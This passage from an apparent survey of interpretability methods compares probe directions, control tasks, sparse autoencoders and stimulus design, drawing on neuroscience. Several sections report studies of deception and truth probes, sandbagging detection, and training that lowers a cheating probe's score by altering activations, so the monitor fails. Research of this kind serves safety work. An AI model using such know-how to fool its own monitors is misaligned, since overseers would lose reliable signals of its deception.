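This is a spike-triggered average with activations in place of stimuli and labels in place of spikes. If p is the share of texts with the property and x̄ is the overall mean, weighting each centred activation by its label gives

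E[y (x − x̄)] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

which points the same way as d.

*Linear discriminant analysis*, a method from 1936, adds the covariance correction:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations around the mean of their own group. The correction for neurons used C, the covariance of all inputs together, but it gives the same direction because C is Σ plus a multiple of ddᵀ. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the corrected direction to classify new examples from the training dataset and the plain difference for other datasets. It also proves that logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, gives the corrected direction if the data are unlimited and both groups have the same covariance.

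For a neuron, the correction removes a bias, because the stimulus causes the response and the experimenter wants the filter that links them. With a probe, the activations don't cause the label; they reflect a property of the text. If the auditor wants to know how they reflect it, the uncorrected average is the better answer.

### Decoding weights and activation patterns

For example, suppose two channels record x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where y is now +1 or −1 and n is a disturbance unrelated to y. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, suggest a heartbeat that contaminates a brain recording as an example of n. The best decoder subtracts the channels, x₁ − x₂ = y, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel contains no information about y, but its weight is as large as the first's because the decoder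 uses it to cancel the heartbeat. The difference of means is (2, 0), which lies along x₁ alone.

Subtracting x₂ makes a detector much more accurate. If n is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of x₁ matches y only 63% of the time, while the sign of x₁ − x₂ always matches it. But a surgeon who read the weights as a map of where the brain carries the signal might cut in the wrong place. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the irrelevant channel gets twice the weight of the relevant one, with the same sign.

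They call w the extraction filter and give a formula for the matching *activation pattern*, which describes how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel:

a = C w / Var(w · x).

Multiplying by C undoes the covariance correction. In the example, it turns (1, −1) back into (1, 0). The filter and the pattern match for every property only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, contrasting decoding probes, which predict a property from activations, with encoding probes, which predict activations from properties.

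| | Difference of means | Discriminant weights |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | μ₁ − μ₀ | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) |
| Counterpart for neurons | STA | Corrected STA |
| Direction in the example | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Best suited to | Describing how the property appears; steering | Detecting the property in data like the training data |

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change behaviour. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference of means as a widely used choice of direction, and the example suggests a reason. Adding (2, 0) to a case with y = −1 gives exactly the activations of a case with y = +1 and the same heartbeat. Adding (1, −1) raises the decoder's output by the same amount but also lowers x₂, so any other part of the system that uses x₂ to track the heartbeat will get it wrong.

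The two directions lie far apart in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared them for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied single activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which it had to answer at once, and trained each probe to predict which activations would make the answer correct. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of 73 and 77 degrees. The weights also varied more with the training data. Each probe had five versions, trained on overlapping sets of questions, and the median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 for the weights of the Llama probes and 0.84 for those of the Qwen probes, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. The patterns almost matched the differences of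 means, as expected, because the two directions are the same for a probe fitted by least squares.

An auditor can't tell from classification accuracy alone which direction they have found. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of three kinds of failure in medical answers, probe weights and contrast vectors pointed in different directions but classified the failures about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for a random control.

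Marks and Tegmark compared the directions by steering. They trained probes on true and false statements about which country a city is in. Then they gave LLaMA-2-13B false statements about the meanings of Spanish words and added each probe's direction to the activations. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true with as much confidence as it did true ones. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and the logistic regression direction was better at making the model label true statements false.

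The size of the push may explain part of the gap in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Any direction other than the difference of means therefore gets a shorter push, with a length proportional to the cosine of its angle to the difference of means. Steering can also succeed with a direction for the wrong property. A difference of means between probable and improbable text, none of it factual, scored 0.70, perhaps because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

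### What a control task rules out

A probe learns from labels, so it may succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise when trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the main task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech from the activations. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

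A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about what the model encodes.

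The control has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. In the reasoning experiment, early activations produced correct answers more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama, the control probes averaged 0.55 and the real ones 0.84, so position explains little of the result.

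Control tasks expose memorisation but not a second property that always accompanies the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property. A probe for ripeness trained on red ripe apples and green unripe ones would be highly selective, because redness is easy to read from the representation and random labels are not, even though the probe would be detecting redness rather than ripeness.

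### How the training contrast sets the direction

For deception probes, the choice of contrast matters more than the rest of the design. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a factual sentence followed an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. They varied the wording of the two instructions, the set of sentences, the layer, and the tokens they averaged over. The wording explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

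With a standard pair of instructions, the probe had an AUC of only 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, so it ranked honest answers above lies more often than not. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. The researchers chose that pair after seeing the results, so 0.697 is an upper limit on what to expect from a pair chosen in advance. Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine out of ten, which shows that the activations contained the information and that the standard pair had produced the wrong direction.

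The same contrast can give nearly opposite directions when computed from different questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) subtracts the activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. The resulting vector nearly reversed depending on whether the model initially assigned higher probability to the correct or the wrong answers in the source questions. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B with one fixed vector meant to favour correct answers, the vector favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even if it was wrong.

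Negation causes a similar reversal in truth probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, where random scores would give 0.5. They ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Probes this reliably wrong have found a real property, such as whether the city and the country belong together, that agrees with truth in plain sentences and disagrees with it in negated ones. Probes from the middle layers largely avoided this reversal.

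Marks and Tegmark reduced this error by training on statements together with their negations. Like the ripe green apples, the negated statements ensured that association alone no longer predicted the label.

### Deception and truth probes on new data

The two-channel example also shows how a good decoder can fail after deployment. Suppose that in new data x₂ has its own disturbance, independent of the one in x₁ and the same size. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ now adds noise instead of removing it. The decoder (1, −1) falls from 100% correct to 59%, while x₁ alone stays at 63%. Discriminant weights depend on correlations in the training data, so they work less well when those correlations change.

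Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a logistic regression probe on Llama 3.1 8B with role-play scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. The probe's AUC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm whether it had traded on inside information, 0.706 on its reports about the trading, and 0.606 on *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the target data had AUCs between 0.869 and 0.950.

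They then expressed the activations in *principal components*, the uncorrelated directions that capture the most variance. When they used labelled target data to choose 8 to 15 of the top 100 components, a probe trained only on role-play came close to the target-trained probes on the two harder tests. An auditor rarely has such labels, so a language model instead read the texts at both extremes of each component and judged whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. Selecting components this way closed 78% of the gap to the best selection for the trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging.

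An auditor can't tell from a low score on new data what the probe has learned instead. To find out, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built three datasets that each set truth against a suspected confounder (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026). In one, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the formatting instruction, while a wrong answer appears in square brackets, which follows it. A probe that detects obedience will therefore label the wrong answer true and the correct one false. The other two datasets set truth against the probability of the answer and against the beliefs of a character the model is playing. All eight earlier probes the team tested failed on at least one dataset.

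Many of these probes also failed on a larger set of 8,916 answers, in which models either answered normally or played characters such as a flat-earther. The study counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, so a probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails here but might be correct under another definition. The bracket test avoids this problem. The researchers' own probe, trained on simple facts plus answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests, but it may still depend on confounders that nobody has thought to test.

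A probe can still work well in some conditions it wasn't trained on. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies reached an average AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Transfer to other model families was more fragile. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long contexts and multi-turn conversations are also harder for probes.

The model can also change while the texts stay the same. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used probes as part of the training signal to discourage behaviour such as cheating on tasks. When training could lower the probe's score by altering the activations directly, the original probe became a much worse detector, even where the cheating had stopped, but a newly fitted linear probe recovered the signal. In some image models, removing a concept's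 linear direction left information about the concept in the covariance of the activations, which a quadratic probe could detect. A difference of means misses this information for the same reason that an STA misses what a complex cell responds to.

### Distortion by a few very large components

Language models often have *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few components on a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined ten models and found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers.

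When one direction holds a share s of the variance and an autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the total explained variance can hide most of the autoencoder's errors. The unexplained share of the remaining variance is then about 1/(1 − s) times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

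The dominant direction also distorts the choice of latents to study. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions became when they set each one to zero, then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. An autoencoder can build the dominant direction from many sets of latents whose other parts cancel, and each run learns a different set. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation and makes the predictions much worse, so the latent looks important.

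The remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output afterwards. This raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. If the autoencoder is already trained, ranking the latents without those that partly align with the dominant direction works about as well.

Delisle and Tan also trained logistic probes on latents for four text-classification tasks, and the remedy changed their average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Simple arithmetic suggests a larger problem for a difference of means taken on the activations themselves. Suppose a property shifts one component by 1, while an unrelated component equals 1,000 on one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere. With 1,000 independent tokens per group, chance alone will typically make the group means differ by 4 or 5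 on the unrelated component, so the probe will point mostly along it. The covariance correction helps here because it divides by that component's large variance. Dividing each component by its standard deviation before taking the difference also helps. Dropping the first token can be enough in some models. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

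### Weights that need no estimating

A model's weights don't list a direction for a property such as lying, so an auditor has to estimate one from examples. A sparse autoencoder latent needs no such estimate because its encoder and decoder vectors are among the autoencoder's weights. The encoder vector is the latent's filter, and the decoder vector, which the latent adds to the reconstruction, corresponds to the activation pattern. Training adjusts the two separately, so they can differ. By the reasoning above, an auditor would use the encoder vector to detect when the latent is active and the decoder vector to steer the model.

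In some autoencoder designs, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents. The main autoencoders in Delisle and Tan's study, for example, keep only the 64 most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. The auditor can still compute exactly from the activations whether a latent is active, but the encoder vector remains a filter on those activations, not on the text.

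## Choosing the inputs with which to probe a model

An auditor who knows a latent's encoder vector still has to find out which texts activate the latent, and the answer depends on which texts the auditor tries. A text corpus is a stimulus set with the same faults as the photographs that physiologists show to animals: its properties are correlated and far from Gaussian. The auditor can accept the correlations, remove them by using noise, or write inputs that break particular correlations.

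| Inputs | What they can establish | What they leave confounded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural texts or images | What drives the unit in ordinary use | Properties that occur together in the dataset | Low, because the inputs already exist |
| Noise or random tokens | The average effect of each pixel or token when the others vary independently | Effects that appear only in meaningful inputs | Very many inputs |
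| Bars, gratings, sentence templates | How the response changes along a few chosen dimensions | Everything that the design holds fixed | Low, but the unit may barely respond |
| Matched pairs that differ in one property | Whether that property matters with the rest unchanged | Whatever else the edit changes | Someone has to write and check every pair |
| Sets that cross two properties | The separate effect of each property, and whether they interact | Properties outside the design | Each further yes-or-no property doubles the set |

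### One neuron, three descriptions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model. One dataset contained questions from the website Quora, two came from Wikipedia, and one from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final-layer activation at a marker that BERT places at the start. This activation is a vector with 768 components, and they treated each component as a neuron.

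The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the sentences that most strongly activated it described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described a character pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

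To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both annotators also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top-activating sentences for random directions in activation space. A coherent list of top-activating examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit encodes anything in particular.

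Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies a separate region, so a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along any given direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a shared topic, and these neighbours differ from one dataset to another.

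They distinguish three ways in which a concept can appear in such a space. A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only within the region of one dataset. A *local* concept forms a cluster but has no direction, although inputs from the cluster can fill the top ten for a direction that happens to point towards it.

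The researchers tested for directions by sorting each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counting how often each of 915 tokens occurred in each group. A token's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the five groups by chance in 1.7% of cases. It did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, so most of the relationships that held in one dataset failed in at least one other. Still, if the datasets were independent, chance would produce a steady trend in all four only about once in 13 million cases, so BERT does have some global directions. Many of them involve common words such as "can" and "is".

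Evidence for the role of local clusters is weaker. Sets in which annotators saw a pattern overlapped more with their sentences' nearest neighbours (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than other sets did (0.010), but both overlaps were small. Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The illusion persisted without these outliers. Even so, an auditor can easily check how many other units share a unit's top examples.

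Researchers using different corpora can describe the same unit differently, even if it is perfectly linear, because the average of the inputs that excite it depends on the correlations in each corpus.

### Latents and labels that depend on the corpus

Sparse autoencoders should give cleaner units than BERT's neurons, but the texts used to train them influence which latents exist, and the texts used for labelling then influence what label each latent gets.

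van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the labels. One language model described each latent, and another used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The researchers repeated the process on two general collections, the Pile and C4, and on Wikipedia and computer code. Stable differences between latents accounted for between 2% and 41% of the variance in the scores, depending on the model and the scoring method. Some disagreement is legitimate, since a latent for programming syntax should do badly on Wikipedia. That can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, where on one score the ten best latents overlapped less than chance would predict. Part of it is sampling noise, because different random draws from one corpus also agreed poorly.

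A latent may also track a concept in one kind of text but not in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that Gemma 2 latents tracking whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

Correlations between features in the training data can distort the latents themselves. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) showed this in toy models with known features by varying how often the features occurred together. Positive correlation mixed a positive component of one feature into the latents for others, and negative correlation mixed in a negative component. Uncorrelated features did not mix. An auditor who reads the encoder vector of an affected latent avoids the bias of averaging, but the vector already contains a similar bias.

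The choice of data matters for safety-related concepts, which are rare in ordinary web text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders trained on the same layer of a small chat model, one with 400 million tokens of text from the Pile and the other with 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. The researchers used latents from each to reconstruct the model's *refusal direction*, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile autoencoder to do better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder. The data also mattered more than whether the model had been trained for chat. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

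The researchers trained only one autoencoder per dataset, but changing only the random starting point also changes the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared runs that differed only in this way and found that, even across nine runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. A gap of 32 to 1 is hard to attribute to the starting point alone, but ruling that out requires repeated runs on each corpus. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable latents have little individual effect and concentrate in subspaces that recur across runs. Different runs seem to divide the same subspace into different latents, so an auditor can trust the subspace more than any one of its latents.

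Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their latents more reproducible, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the small-sample autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did.

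The researchers also found that picking activations that lay far apart, rather than at random, gave latents with better-scoring descriptions in 79% of comparisons but made the reconstruction less faithful to the model. Latents that are easy to label therefore don't always best reflect the model's activity. When an existing autoencoder lacks the concepts an auditor needs, *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) recommends adding a second one trained on more than 50 million tokens from the relevant domain.

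### White noise and random tokens

White noise avoids correlations altogether. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin fed a million noise images to a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They then averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The network classified most of the noise images as 8s, but it classified the average of those images as a 2.

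An average can be informative even when it isn't recognisable. Borji and Lin used the averages as templates and assigned each real digit to the template it overlapped with most. The network's templates got 25.8% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. The templates of a simpler classifier, logistic regression, didn't look like digits at all but got 47.6% right.

Noise can also expose a shortcut that doesn't show up on normal test images. In one experiment, researchers added a small cross to the corner of half the zeros in a training set and labelled those zeros as ones. The network performed almost perfectly on clean test images, but its noise averages showed a strong pattern where the cross had been. This method is valuable to auditors looking for a hidden trigger because it doesn't require examples of the trigger, which they don't have.

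The method did much worse on networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Even with a million images of noise with some natural structure, one network left 564 categories empty, and two others put every image into a single category. The images were far smaller than those the networks had been trained on, which may explain part of the failure. But noise is also unlikely to contain what a deep unit responds to, and if the unit never responds, the method has nothing to average.

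Using noise with more structure reduces the number of inputs needed. With plain noise, the digit templates began to look like digits after about 10,000 images, while noise from a generator briefly trained on digits needed only about 100. But the generator's noise has the correlations of real digits, so its average may look like a digit because of them, which is the original problem again.

Random tokens resemble white noise in that the token at one position carries no information about the token at another. But they lack spherical symmetry, which the guarantee for the spike-triggered average also requires. If each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary, the inputs resemble those with a single non-zero component, on which the average failed in Schwartz and colleagues' simulation. The auditor can instead use the vectors that the model assigns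 to tokens, but these form an irregular cloud of points, and the mirror image of one token's vector generally belongs to no token. Gaussian noise added to these vectors would be symmetric, but the resulting vectors would no longer correspond to any text.

With independently drawn random tokens, the auditor can measure the effect of a given token at a given position, averaged over random surroundings. This effect is the average response to sequences with that token in that position, minus the overall average. With a vocabulary of 50,000, showing each token about 100 times at each position takes 5 million sequences. A particular pair of neighbouring tokens would occur at a given position only once in 2.5 billion sequences on average, so a latent that responds only to a longer phrase will almost never be active. The auditor can also shuffle the words of real texts, which takes less computation.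 If a latent is as active on the shuffled text as on the original, it responds to the words and not to what the sentences assert.

### Bars, gratings and sentence templates

Physiologists often begin with simple shapes whose position, angle and size they control. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) tested this approach on three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. Fu showed the units 33,984 black or white bars, then summed the bars that drew at least half of a unit's maximum response to map the part of the image that excites it. For comparison, Fu made a reference map from gradients on the 100 natural image patches that excited the unit most.

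In AlexNet's second layer, the two maps largely agreed on the centre of this area, with a correlation of 0.81 for horizontal position. The correlation fell quickly in deeper layers. VGG16 showed a similar decline, while ResNet18 fluctuated from layer to layer. One unit in AlexNet's third layer responded to a magenta spot near the centre, but the map made with black and white bars put its area on the wrong side. Coloured bars corrected this unit's map, but the correlation still generally fell in deeper layers.

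Deep units seem to need a combination of shape, colour and texture that no bar contains. None of AlexNet's units responded as strongly to its best bar as to its best natural image, and for most units the response to the best bar was less than half the average response to the ten best natural images. Fu also checked the reference maps by covering parts of the natural images and measuring how the response changed. The two methods agreed almost perfectly, but both used the same selected images, so any bias in the selection would affect both.

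Templates such as "The city of X is in Y" are the language-model equivalent of bars, and an auditor can check them in a similar way. The *activation ratio* is a unit's response to a constructed input divided by its strongest response to any input in a reference dataset. If no template brings the ratio near 1, the templates probably lack something the unit responds to, and the auditor is studying only the unit's weak responses.

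### Inputs that leave two explanations tied

Weak responses can mislead even when they follow a clean pattern, because different units may behave almost identically over a narrow range. DiMattina and Zhang call one form of this problem *continuous parameter confounding*. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

r = v g(w x).

The experimenter knows the shape of g and wants to estimate the weights w and v from noisy responses. When x stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the hidden unit uses only a small part of the curve g, where a power function, g(u) = A u^α, fits well. The response is then

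r = A v w^α x^α,

so the data determine only the product v w^α. Doubling w and dividing v by 2^α leaves every prediction unchanged. The estimates from different datasets lie scattered along a whole curve of pairs (w, v), all of which fit about equally well. When x ranges from −2 to 2, the hidden unit uses a part of g that a power function fits poorly, and the estimates gather around the true values.

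A unit's threshold and its maximum can be confused in a similar way. For example, the two S-shaped units r = 1/(1 + e^(4−x)) and r = 2/(1 + 2e^(4−x)) have responses of 0.0180 and 0.0181 at x = 0, a difference that any realistic noise would hide. At x = 8, their responses are 0.98 and 1.93.

White noise doesn't solve this problem and can cause it. In a second example from DiMattina and Zhang, a small area excites a unit and a larger one inhibits it. Random patterns trigger both effects, so the unit never responds strongly, and the experimenter can't separate its threshold from its output weight. Inputs designed for the purpose had a complex correlated structure and made it possible to recover the true values.

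This version of the problem seldom matters for AI models, because an auditor can read a model's weights and gets the same response to the same input every time. But the same logic applies to labels. A label is a rough model of a latent and always makes some errors, so if two labels make nearly the same predictions on the auditor's texts, the auditor can't tell the small difference between them from those errors.

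For two models f₁ and f₂ with Gaussian noise, the input x that best separates them maximises [f₁(x) − f₂(x)]². DiMattina and Zhang describe a simulation in which a neuron added two signals and the rival model multiplied them. After a first round of inputs designed to estimate the models' parameters, a standard statistical criterion picked the right model only about half the time. After 500 more inputs chosen to separate the models, it picked the right model in 24 of 25 runs, whereas additional random inputs didn't help.

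### Matched pairs and the "reasoning" latents

A latent labelled "reasoning" may respond to reasoning itself or to words that often accompany it. Texts in which a model works through a problem step by step contain words such as "wait" and "but" more often than direct answers do. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most excited each latent into texts without reasoning, so that the original and altered texts differed only in those tokens. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the insertion, depending on the combination.

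For latents that did not respond, a language model wrote new texts that activated them but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased reasoning texts so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the latents. The researchers found no latent whose activity tracked reasoning in all these tests.

The insertion test compares the altered text with the original, not with reasoning text. It therefore shows that the tokens are enough to raise a latent's activity, but a latent that responded to both the tokens and the reasoning would give the same result. Inserting tokens also makes the text less natural, and some latents may react to that.

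Ma and colleagues suggest why autoencoders might favour such cues. Training penalises activity, which in their simplified model reduces every component by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that to zero. Suppose reasoning adds a cue of strength 1 along one direction, plus variation of total strength 1 spread over 100 other directions. The component along each of those directions is then about 0.1. A reduction of 0.3 leaves 0.7 of the cue and removes almost everything else. This example covers only an idealised step of the computation, but it suggests that a complex behaviour with many forms is less likely to get its own latent than a simple word that accompanies it.

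### A crossed input set for two labels

Suppose one label for a latent is "a speaker is lying" and a rival label is "words about deception". In a corpus of 1,000 texts, 100 contain a lie, 100 contain words such as "deceive" or "betray", and 90 contain both. The latent responds only to the words. The "lying" label still predicts its activity correctly for 980 texts, and about nine in ten of its top-activating examples contain a lie. The labels disagree on only 20 texts, and a larger sample from the same source would contain about the same proportion of such texts.

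Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of text. For each kind, the table shows whether each account of the latent predicts that it will be active (1) or inactive (0).

| Account of the latent | Lie, deception words | Lie, neutral words | Honest, deception words | Honest, neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to lying | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to the words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
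| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four accounts match on the two outer columns, which make up 98% of the corpus, and differ only on the inner ones. With equal numbers of each kind of text, the "words" label would always be right and the "lying" label only half the time.

Real latents give graded responses, so the auditor compares averages. The effect of lying is the average response to the two kinds of lie minus the average response to the two kinds of honest text. The auditor calculates the effect of the words in the same way. The interaction is the first column minus the second, minus the third, plus the fourth. It is 0 for a latent that responds to only one of the properties, 1 for a latent that responds only when both are present, and −1 for a latent that responds when either is present.

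The auditor could build the set starting from a scenario in which a seller reads a mechanic's report on a car and then tells a buyer about the brakes. The report finds the brakes fine or faulty, and the seller calls them fine or faulty. A lie is a mismatch between the two, so it can't be identified from the report or the statement alone, and the word "faulty" occurs as often in lies as in honest answers. The seller begins with either "I won't deceive you" or "I won't bore you", so the deception word can be included or left out with little change in length. This gives eight versions, and 50 scenarios with different people and objects would give 400 texts. The auditor should read the latent at the same point in every version, such as the last word of the seller's statement.

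Every lie in this design still contradicts the report, so a latent that responds to contradictions would look like one that responds to lying. The auditor can add versions in which the seller has never seen the report, so that the same false statement is an honest mistake. This doubles the set to 800 texts, and excluding any further rival label may double it again.

The set also tests only for lies told by a character. To test for the model's own lies, the auditor has to put the model in the seller's place and let it answer, and can then no longer control how many texts of each kind there are. If the model rarely lies, two of the four columns will be almost empty. The auditor could fill them by writing lies into the model's answers, but then the model would not have chosen to lie.

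## Searching for the strongest image with a living neuron in the loop

Closed-loop search uses a unit's responses to choose the next inputs, so it can find properties that the designer of a fixed set of inputs may not have thought to test. A run ends with an input that excites the unit strongly. That input reflects what the unit encodes, but it also depends on the image generator, the limits on brightness and contrast, the starting point, and the neuron's noise and adaptation.

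### One run, step by step

An image of 256 by 256 colour pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers, and nearly every combination of values looks like television static. Experimenters therefore use a *generator*, a network that turns a short code into an image, and search over codes instead of pixels.

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on macaque neurons that used an image generator trained on more than a million photographs. The generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image.

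1. They began with 40 codes whose images were random grey textures.
2. They showed each image once, for a tenth of a second, while the monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point. The image's score was the neuron's firing between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, minus its background firing.
3. They kept the ten codes with the highest scores unchanged.
4. They made 30 new codes with a *genetic algorithm*. Each new code combined two parents in a ratio of three to one, and codes with high scores became parents more often. Every number in the new code then had a one-in-four chance of a random change.
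5. They showed the 40 resulting images and repeated the cycle, up to 250 times in one to three hours.

The procedure needs only the codes and the scores, so it works without any knowledge of how the neuron connects to the eye.

Later experiments mostly used *CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) instead of the genetic algorithm. It draws each batch of codes from a Gaussian distribution, moves the centre towards the codes that scored best, and widens the distribution along directions that recently led to higher scores. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, used it in more than 250 runs on two monkeys. The firing rate got halfway to its maximum in about 11 cycles at sites in the earliest visual areas, and in about 17 in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps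 to recognise objects.

### What the first runs found

Ponce and colleagues worked mainly in inferotemporal cortex, where the evolved images raised the firing rate significantly in 45 of 46 runs. They also compared each site's strongest response to an evolved image with its strongest response to the comparison images, most of them natural. The two differed significantly in 25 runs, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in 24 of these.

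The images evolved for one neuron on three different days were similar, each showing a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded most strongly to monkeys' torsos and faces. At another recording site, photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown drew four more spikes per second than the evolved images.

The researchers also ran the search in the primary visual cortex (V1), where they could check the results. They measured each site's preferred orientation with striped gratings and compared it with the orientations in the evolved images. The two profiles had an average correlation of 0.59, versus 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

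### Ten thousand presentations against 1.4 million photographs

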